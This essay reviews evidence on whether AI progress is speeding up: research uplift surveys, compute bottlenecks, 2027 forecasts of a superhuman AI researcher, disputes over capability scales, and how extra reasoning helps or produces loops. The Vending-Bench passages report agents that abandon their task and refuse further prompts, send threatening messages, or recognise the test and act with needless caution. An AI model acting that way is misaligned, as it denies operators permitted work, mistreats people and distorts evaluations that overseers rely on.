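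Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, so part of the disagreement remains unexplained. For Greenblatt's method to require an uplift of 40, labour's exponent would have to be about 0.25 instead of 0.55. A fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by only about 1.3 times. Anthropic may think that experiments limit research much more than Greenblatt thinks they do. Or it may not have taken the fourfold figure literally, and would want to see a survey result of 40 before believing that progress had doubled.

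Greenblatt didn't believe the fourfold uplift either. In April he guessed 1.55, which in his formula makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. He and Anthropic agreed that the pace of progress hadn't doubled, but disagreed about how close a true fourfold uplift would come to doubling it.

People can mean several things by uplift. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in an hour, each of which would have taken an hour by hand. AI made that work ten times as fast, but without it the researcher might have made only the two charts that mattered and spent the rest of the time on something else. Greenblatt asks how much faster people would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off. Asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI usually gives a larger number, and so does counting the share of code that AI writes.

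Anthropic's survey was poorly suited to telling these apart. It was an informal poll on the company's Slack, and 130 people chose to answer. They picked from a list of options instead of giving their own figure, and the question included an example of 1.25 times that may have influenced them. The question was about their teams' core projects, which may leave out planning and coordination. Anthropic cautioned that quick reactions wouldn't produce reliable figures, especially as many people now did different work from before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, had already called for a larger sample, finer answer options and changes to the wording of the company's surveys.

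Other evidence from inside the company is more consistent with AI doing a large amount of work than with an equally large uplift. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

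By the autumn both of April's formulas looked doubtful. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the report. If progress has roughly doubled and the staff's figure of 12 for uplift is accurate, both formulas are wrong. Anthropic thought a doubling would take an uplift of 40, while Greenblatt's formula predicts that an uplift of 12 would nearly triple progress. If the true uplift is near 6, about half the staff's figure, Greenblatt's formula fits well.

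### Experiments need compute

The main objection to this view is that faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. When Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already backlogged for lack of compute, so a huge supply of extra labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. Small experiments need less compute, but their results can be misleading. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

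Cotra and Greenblatt both include experiment compute in their formulas. But in a Cobb-Douglas formula labour can always make up for a lack of compute, if there is enough of it. Labour and compute might instead be more like cooks and ovens, where extra cooks soon stop helping. One formula of that kind is:

rate of software progress = 2 / (1/labour + 1/experiment compute)

The table compares it with Cotra's formula when labour grows and experiment compute stays the same.

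| Labour uplift | Software progress, Cotra's formula | Software progress, cooks and ovens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 10 | 3.2 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |
| 100 | 10 times as fast | 1.98 times as fast |

In the right-hand column, progress never quite doubles, even with unlimited labour. METR's findings are hard to reconcile with a limit that low. If AI labour has doubled overall progress, software must be improving more than twice as fast, which is impossible under this formula. A looser limit, say a fivefold speed-up, would fit the findings as well as Cotra's formula does. A formula with that limit and Cotra's would differ sharply only at much larger uplifts, which no company has reached. So if METR is right about the cause, the evidence from Anthropic counts against a severe bottleneck today. It doesn't rule out one that would stop a runaway loop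 later.

The severity of the bottleneck also depends on which tasks AI can take over. The economist Jones (2025) models research in any field with three quantities: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. AI might relieve the bottleneck by designing experiments that need less compute, or by choosing experiments better so that fewer are wasted, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weak at this.

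### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The most detailed forecast based on this view comes from the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

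METR's assessment influenced them most. They read it as showing that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and then estimated the date in six ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research taste, their skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
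| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each ECI point gained | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The method based on labour uplift is the easiest to follow. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used a version of it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to predict an earlier milestone, an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they track the excess over 1. Daniel Kokotajlo put the uplift for coding at 2, assumed that the excess doubles every five months, and set the milestone at an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings,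 or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. If the uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff thought in April, the milestone would arrive about eight months sooner.

The rate of growth comes partly from the same surveys, in which the staff's estimate rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these figures mean that the excess over 1 was doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues assume slower growth because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, and they think the staff probably overestimate. They also mention a METR study that found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR believed this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. If the staff always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the starting point is too high and the milestone comes later than predicted.

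The forecast for 2027 doesn't depend entirely on the gains compounding. The estimate from research taste assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, and still gives a date in 2027. The estimate from automation levels also leaves out further acceleration. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reported in September that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to the company's own figures. Because neither estimate assumes further acceleration, a sceptic about runaway loops could accept the date and still deny that progress would explode afterwards. The date from Davidson's model, by contrast, is conditional on a software-only singularity, so it can't be evidence that one will happen.

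Most of the methods use information about one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. If METR has overestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, or if the company's staff have misjudged their own work, several of the dates move later together. The February date is also weak because its method discards nearly all of the AI Futures Model's runs and bases its prediction on the few that are left. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version gave a 1.7-fold speed-up by November less than a 4% chance. When the group required the runs it kept to match a smaller speed-up in May as well, the date moved later.

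All six dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down, which Lifland and colleagues are urging the companies to do.

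## The view that present measures cannot settle the question

Ord argues that each gain in capability takes more resources than the one before, and Cotra argues that gains now come faster. Both compare amounts of progress, which requires a way to measure how much better one model is than another. People who hold the third view think nobody has one. Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the fullest case for this view in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, an essay written with support from Forethought. The y-axis is the vertical axis, which shows capability on a graph of AI progress. Lewis accepts that models are getting better, but thinks we can learn little more from the numbers on that axis than the order of the models. If so, we can't tell from the shape of the line whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

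### What "faster" needs from a scale

Temperature illustrates what different scales allow. Cold, warm and hot form an ordinal scale, which gives only an order, so we can't tell whether the step from cold to warm is as big as the step from warm to hot. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same amount, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a rise as going from 20 to 30. But zero on this scale is the freezing point of water, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. In kelvins, 10°C and 20°C are about 283 and 293, so the warmer temperature is only about 3.5% hotter.

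We need only a ranking to call one model better than another. Describing progress as "faster", "slower" or "a big leap" means comparing the sizes of gains, which requires at least an interval scale. Calling a model "twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, and so does claiming that capability grows exponentially, meaning by the same percentage every year. The table gives invented scores on three tests for the same four models, released a year apart.

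| Model | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Year 3 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Year 4 | 40 | 80 | 45 |

All three tests rank the models in the same order, but progress is steady on test A, accelerates on test B and slows on test C. If we can trust only the order, we have no reason to prefer one of these trends to the others.

A system that answers 20 benchmark questions correctly is not necessarily twice as capable as one that answers 10. Lewis points out that nobody would call a student who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test 50% better at maths than one who gets 4. The value of a higher score also depends on the task. An autopilot that handles 99% of situations is too dangerous to use, so nearly all the value is in the last fraction of a percent. A system that solves one open scientific problem in a hundred could already be very valuable,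 and a higher success rate would add less.

Epoch AI claims that its capabilities index (ECI) shows how far apart models are, as well as how they rank. It calls the index linear and writes that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also treats a change in the index's slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. Whether this is justified depends on how Epoch AI converts benchmark scores into index points.

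### How the index gets its units

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark with a high slope, α, separates models of similar capability sharply, because a small rise in capability produces a large rise in score. Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues used a program to find the values that came closest to reproducing 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

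Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1, and one model scores 88% on it. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the formula puts that model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Another model scores 27%, and since σ(−1) is about 0.27, it is 1 unit below. The two models are therefore 3 units apart.

The figure of 3 depends on the curve as much as on the scores. The simplest alternative is a straight line, on which the score rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 100%. In the table, the step from 27% to 50% counts as 1 unit on both the curve and the line, so that the steps above 50% can be compared.

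| Rise in score | Size with the logistic curve | Size with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.3 |

If the best models made these steps in three successive years, the logistic curve would show as much progress in the last year as in the first, while the straight line would show 70% less in the last year than in the first. Ho and colleagues tried both on their data and found that they fit about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation in scores, so the data give no reason to choose between them.

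Better data could, in principle, settle the question. Lewis mentions that the curve behind Elo ratings in chess was changed because weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted. The curves differ most for scores near 0 and 100%, where AI benchmarks are too noisy for a similar test.

The choice of curve matters less for the whole index than for a single benchmark, because a model near the top of an easy benchmark is usually in the middle of a harder one. Lewis agrees that another curve would change particular gaps but leave the overall chart much the same. However, replacing every model's ECI with its rank also leaves the chart much the same (the correlation is about 0.97), and ranks are useless for measuring pace. The top rank rises by one if a company releases a single very strong model, but by a hundred if it releases the same improvement as a hundred small upgrades.

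Equal gains on the index may also not be equally impressive. Ho and colleagues put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 of their original units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1, though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that people had got used to the models released in between, or that there was too little data on GPT-3. Lewis's explanation is that nothing in the method makes equal intervals equally impressive. People's impressions may well be wrong, but if so, Epoch can't use them to show that its units are equal.

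### Tests made to separate current models

Researchers also design benchmarks around what current models can do, because a test that those models all fail or all pass is of little use. METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years.

Lewis describes how this could produce a misleading chart. Suppose models have almost stopped improving, but each new benchmark separates them more finely than the last. Tiny gains in ability then produce large gains in scores. The slope α should correct for this, since a given rise in score counts as a smaller gain in capability when the slope is high. But the correction is right only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores can establish only the order of the models. Benchmarks that separated models less and less finely could hide a real acceleration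 in the same way.

The mix of skills that an index measures can change too. Suppose that every year models gain 2 units in reasoning and 1 in general knowledge. An index that weights the two equally rises by 1.5 a year. If researchers then add so many reasoning tests that reasoning counts for 80%, the index rises by 1.8 a year. Progress would then look 20% faster, though the models are improving at the same rate as before.

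Lewis suspects that something like this happened in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that capability had risen almost twice as fast since that April. Companies began releasing reasoning models a few months later, but researchers were also releasing many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where those models were strongest. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, but admits that this fits the suspicion without confirming it. The benchmarks may have become sharper and the formula may have corrected for it properly, or the older ones may only look less sharp because most of the models tested on them score close to 100%.

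Changing the tasks can change the measured trend. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore gave a slightly different trend. Even with a perfect scale, noise can look like acceleration. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant rate, their method for detecting accelerations falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

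### Why time horizons grow exponentially

The time horizon seems to avoid these problems, because minutes have a true zero and two hours really is twice as long as one. But METR calculates it with nearly the same formula, which METR (2026) gives as:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope. Log h replaces capability in the ECI formula, and log t replaces difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch has to infer it from the scores.

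METR tests models on its whole set of tasks, so the share that a model completes nearly determines log h, the logarithm of its time horizon. Lewis found that the horizon roughly doubled with each extra 6 percentage points. If a model that completes 60% of the tasks has a one-hour horizon, successors at 66%, 72% and 78% would have horizons of about 2, 4 and 8 hours. Steady gains in the share of tasks completed therefore appear as exponential growth in the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) similarly reports that accuracy on HCAST, one of METR's task sets, is enough by itself to reproduce the exponential trend.

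The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian supports this reading. Besides correcting the horizons, they estimated each model's ability at the tasks without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly on a logarithmic axis, more closely than the corrected horizons did. They think METR's method may measure this ability more than a time horizon in the strict sense.

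The exponential trend is still an empirical finding, not just a product of the mathematics. METR timed people separately, so human time could have had little to do with what models find hard. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of priced software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success and a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours the job takes. On METR's tasks the link with human time is strong, so the length of the tasks models can do, measured by how long they take people, really has grown exponentially, though it is less clear what that means for ability.

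Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because of how human task times increase with difficulty. Each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs. If the time doubles with each step, a model that climbs one step every six months has a time horizon that doubles every six months, even though its ability rises by the same amount each time. Research on how long people take over test questions supports this pattern. The length of a task also depends heavily on who does it. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers did tasks from METR's code about ten times as fast as the people METR hired.

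*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether time measures difficulty in general. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard as Shannon's.

Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.6 has more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5. If the horizon measured ability, that single update would have added more ability than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which is a strange result. The case for treating the horizon as a measure of usefulness is better, since employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis finds this reasonable but thinks the horizon and usefulness are only loosely linked. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. A better model may need help half as often,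 but each remaining failure may be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

The assumed curve can also distort the estimated horizon. METR took Opus 4.6's results and counted every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The resulting hypothetical model is strictly better, but its 50% horizon is 9 hours instead of 12. For a strong model, removing failures on easy tasks makes the best-fitting curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. Across the reasonable curves METR tried, the horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. METR argues that horizons have grown over several orders of magnitude, so errors of this size hardly affect the long-run doubling time.

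That is a good defence of the trend in horizons, but it doesn't show that ability grows exponentially. Ord's argument about rising costs has a similar weakness, since it matters only if equal gains in accuracy are equal gains in something we care about.

### What survives the criticism

Lewis's argument leaves the ranking of models largely intact. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested models on mathematical programming problems and fitted two different curves for how success falls as human time rises. The two curves agreed closely on the ranking and gave horizons of roughly similar size. A ranking can refute the claim that models have stopped improving, provided that new models keep beating old ones on a wide range of tests, but it can't show whether improvement is speeding up.

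Another way to avoid units of ability is to measure the money or compute needed to reach a fixed level, since both have true zeros. Roodman and Bye could measure the fall in the price of a given score because they only had to know that two models did equally well. The threshold for a runaway loop also concerns compute, since it depends on how quickly software efficiency doubles. Lewis accepts such comparisons of efficiency, but adds that ten times the effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable. The estimates are also very rough. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, depending on the level of capability.

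Defenders of the measures can also point out that the measures agree with each other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension of general capability dominates the scores, because models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random a hundred times, their estimate of the yearly gain in capability mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. Their capability scores also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match.

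This is good evidence that the measures track something real, but it doesn't make their units equal. Early thermometers had the same problem. Mercury and alcohol both expand when heated, but not quite evenly, so two thermometers could both show which of two things was hotter but give different values for the difference. Scientists took a long time to resolve this, working back and forth between theory and better instruments. Lewis thinks AI might one day have a comparable theory but doesn't yet.

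Agreement about a change of pace would be stronger evidence, and both measures do show one in 2024. Capability on Ho and colleagues' scale began to rise 1.95 times as fast, and the doubling time of METR's horizon may have fallen from seven months to four. Lewis replies that the same artefact could have produced both changes. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly very short single actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs from HCAST. Scores began to rise faster just as models got past the short tasks. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because they require many steps in a row. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 98% raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 36% to 67%. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look like a speed-up once models reached the longer tasks. The arrival of reasoning benchmarks would have affected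 the ECI in the same way at about the same time.

Epoch AI's curve-fitting study offers Lewis some support, since it found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark with a fairly low slope, but one exception isn't much evidence. Refitting the index to the older and newer benchmarks separately would test the idea more directly, but Lewis didn't do this because he thought the data would become too sparse. Even if the explanation is right, it covers only one bend, because a change of tests in 2024 can't account for a later speed-up on the same tests.

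Some questions can be answered without a scale. A mathematician can check whether a model proved a theorem, and an employer can judge whether it did the job. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment didn't need units of capability to reject the agents' papers. Lewis recommends replacing general questions with specific ones where possible, so someone worried about AI and cybersecurity would look at incidents or insurance premiums. For a broad summary, Lewis considers economic measures perhaps the least bad. The extra amount that customers will pay for a better model shows how much more it is worth to them, though not how much more capable it is. Economic measures also lag behind capability, because economic effects depend on products and people's habits as well.

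But yes-or-no questions can't replace a measure of pace. If models prove two famous theorems one year and six the next, progress may have accelerated, or the six may have been only slightly harder than the two. To tell which, we would have to know how far apart the theorems are in difficulty, which requires an interval scale.

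## Whether longer reasoning and longer agent runs make progress or repeat themselves

Researchers can test whether extra inference compute helps by giving a model the same tasks with a small budget and then a large one, and counting how many it completes each time. This comparison doesn't require a scale for measuring ability. In results from 2025 and 2026, some models were still making progress after tens of millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while others repeated the same sentence until their budget ran out.

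### How repetition feeds itself

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text from which the model calculates the next probabilities. In ordinary text, a line that has already appeared several times in a row often appears again, as in a song, so a model trained to predict text learns to assign a higher probability to a line that has already been repeated. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of repeating its last sentence each time. The chance of five more repetitions in a row is then about 3%. If earlier repetitions have raised that 50% to 95%, the chance of five more in a row is about 77%.

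A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher settings, it sometimes picks a less probable one, which can break a loop.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often openly available reasoning models get stuck in loops on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token passage at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion in 37%. Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest.

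OpenThinker3-1.5B learned by imitating a larger model, QwQ-32B, but it looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A perfect imitation would loop as rarely as the original, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect learning, which can cause loops in two ways.

One reason models loop is that repeating something is easier than finding the next step. Suppose at some point in a proof, the larger model takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The smaller model can't tell which of five possible steps is right, so it divides the 70% among them and gives each 14%. Restating the fact is now the most probable choice at 30%, so at temperature zero the model does it every time. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a route-finding puzzle with these proportions. At temperature zero, it often went back and forth between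 the start and the first junction, and it reached the goal 5% of the time, whereas guessing would have succeeded 20% of the time.

A model can also repeat a mistake. One model reached a contradiction while counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It started again several times, each time making the same error and reaching the same contradiction. In a second puzzle, the routes from a junction were chosen at random in the training examples, so the model should not have preferred any of them. It developed slight preferences anyway, and its first choice stayed the same from one visit to the next 80% of the time. At temperature zero it solved 44% of these puzzles.

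Raising the temperature lifted that to about 99%. It helped less where the right step was hard to learn. The loops mostly disappeared, but the model still took 2.7 times as many steps as a perfect learner, even with training examples that explored wrong routes. Pipis and colleagues therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap and prefer to change the training. In the second puzzle, training examples that slightly favoured untried routes removed the loops even at temperature zero. For real models, they suggest adding hints to the training text at the steps a smaller model finds hard. The models they tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They suspect that any model, however large, will loop on hard enough problems, but they have not tested this.

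### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

A model can write something new at every step and still end up with a worse answer. *Inverse scaling* means that accuracy on a task falls as a model gets more of something that usually helps. In earlier examples, larger models did worse because they relied more on misleading signals. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. If a question contains a striking but irrelevant number, a model that answers quickly may ignore it, while one that reasons for longer has more chances to find a use for it. Because the researchers built their tasks to bring out this effect, the results don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

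Less artificial tests show a milder version of this. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made five models keep working on four kinds of task until they had used up a fixed budget. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, though in some cases it fell from the start. Some of the falls may be due to chance, because each budget was tested in a new run, where the agent could make different mistakes.

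The widest comparison is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, a model could submit multiple answers, and a second model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, but kept their correct answers on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks. A likely reason is that a model can run a program to see whether it works, but had no similar way to test its medical advice.

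The newest models in that part of the study came out in early 2026, so the problem had not gone away by then. There is less evidence about later models. *OpenRUA* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control robots and found that raising its reasoning effort from medium to high increased its success rate from 62.5% to 69%. With 200 trials at each setting, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a decline. Robot control is also very different from the tasks built to mislead a model, on which GPT-6 Astra might still do worse with more reasoning.

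### Agents with a vending machine

An agent can get stuck in more ways than a model answering a question, because it also has to keep track of what is happening around it. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The agent had to order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the money. Each step is easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs. One person, who tried the task once, finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model went off course in some runs.

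Most of the failures began with the same small mistake, in which the agent read the delivery date in an email and tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person would have waited and tried again. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to do anything more, though the simulation prompted it hundreds of times. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini wrote out the names of its commands instead of issuing them. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily threats that ended with a demand for payment within one second.

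Running out of memory doesn't explain these breakdowns. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, but Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. Across models, the day the memory filled was only weakly related to the day sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Removing the daily fee didn't increase its sales either, and it tended to wait day after day.

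Those models are now about two years old. Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since made a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was turning its $500 into $15,515 on average. Andon Labs found that the best models tended to use their tools at a steady rate all year, without the decline that ended so many of the earlier runs. In November, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). There is still a lot of room for improvement, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

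Newer models don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 of its predecessor, Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, with $9,628. According to 新智元, it recognised the test, remembered details from the paper about it and suspected that suppliers and customers were traps. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid 40% more than necessary. Andon Labs attributed only part of the low score to this caution. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that the final result of such a simulation reveals little about why an agent did badly. Fable 5.2 kept running its business, though poorly, so its failure differed from the earlier loops.

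Agents have also started to run real businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. In early figures, a shop called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these losses don't show that the agents are stuck.

### Many attempts instead of one long one

A company can also spend inference compute on many separate attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

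pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so pass@100 is about 63%.

However, those hundred attempts contain on average one right answer and 99 wrong ones, and somebody has to find the right one. Picking at random succeeds only 1% of the time. A proof checker that accepts only correct proofs gives the full 63%. A check that accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones passes, on average, one right answer and about five wrong ones, so an answer that passes is right only about 17% of the time. Making a thousand attempts instead of a hundred doesn't improve this, because it adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

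Published results also depend on how answers are checked. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites work in which performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, and lists feedback accuracy among the factors that affect such gains. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any answer in it was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. In a small trial, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

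The formula also goes wrong if p is an average over different problems. Suppose a model's first attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average across 100 problems. If its chance is 1% on every problem, a hundred attempts at each will solve about 63 of them. If its chance is 10% on ten problems and zero on the other 90, a hundred attempts at each will solve about ten, and further attempts will not solve any of the 90. Real benchmarks lie somewhere between these cases. Every attempt comes from the same weights, so if the model lacks a necessary idea or has learned something false, starting again may not help. Successive attempts within one run are even less independent, because the model reads its earlier failures as it writes the next answer.

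McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the single run succeeded 42% of the time, while at least one of the ten was right 61% of the time. Splitting the budget helped much less on tasks that take many steps with tools, such as SWE-Bench Pro, where success rose from 67% to 70%. This comparison favours the short runs because it assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. Even so, newer models gained less from splitting, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run on FrontierMath's research-level mathematics problems. These models seem to have become better at using a long run, though the comparison covers only twelve problems. The number of attempts also matters when judging what reinforcement learning adds, because training can raise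 first-attempt success without making any new problem solvable.

### Where the curve flattens

McFadyen and colleagues also compared the token budgets that evaluators usually allow with much larger ones. TerminalBench, one of the benchmarks in the table, consists of command-line tasks. The last column shows the equivalent gain for a tenfold increase in tokens, because the budgets grew by very different factors.

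| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

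TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at the end. HealthBench scores had leveled off before 16,000 tokens. These figures are averages and only a rough guide, because gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. Even the steepest curves fit Ord's point that each further gain takes more computation.

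An earlier study, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (January 2026), tested two models on cybersecurity exercises. Their success rate rose much more slowly after about 150,000 tokens, and on Cybench, the harder set of exercises, a much larger token budget barely raised it. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on another set of cybersecurity exercises. The tasks and models differ, so the gap between the results doesn't measure progress, but a budget large enough for one model can be far too small for another.

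On FrontierMath, newer models mostly keep gaining from added computation for longer. The two oldest models tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally went on improving. The pattern is less clear on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. In a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off after little progress, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps. Across the benchmarks, newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and, on all but HealthBench, by solving tasks more reliably. They also used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, though less consistently (on four of six benchmarks). A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss some of the progress between generations.

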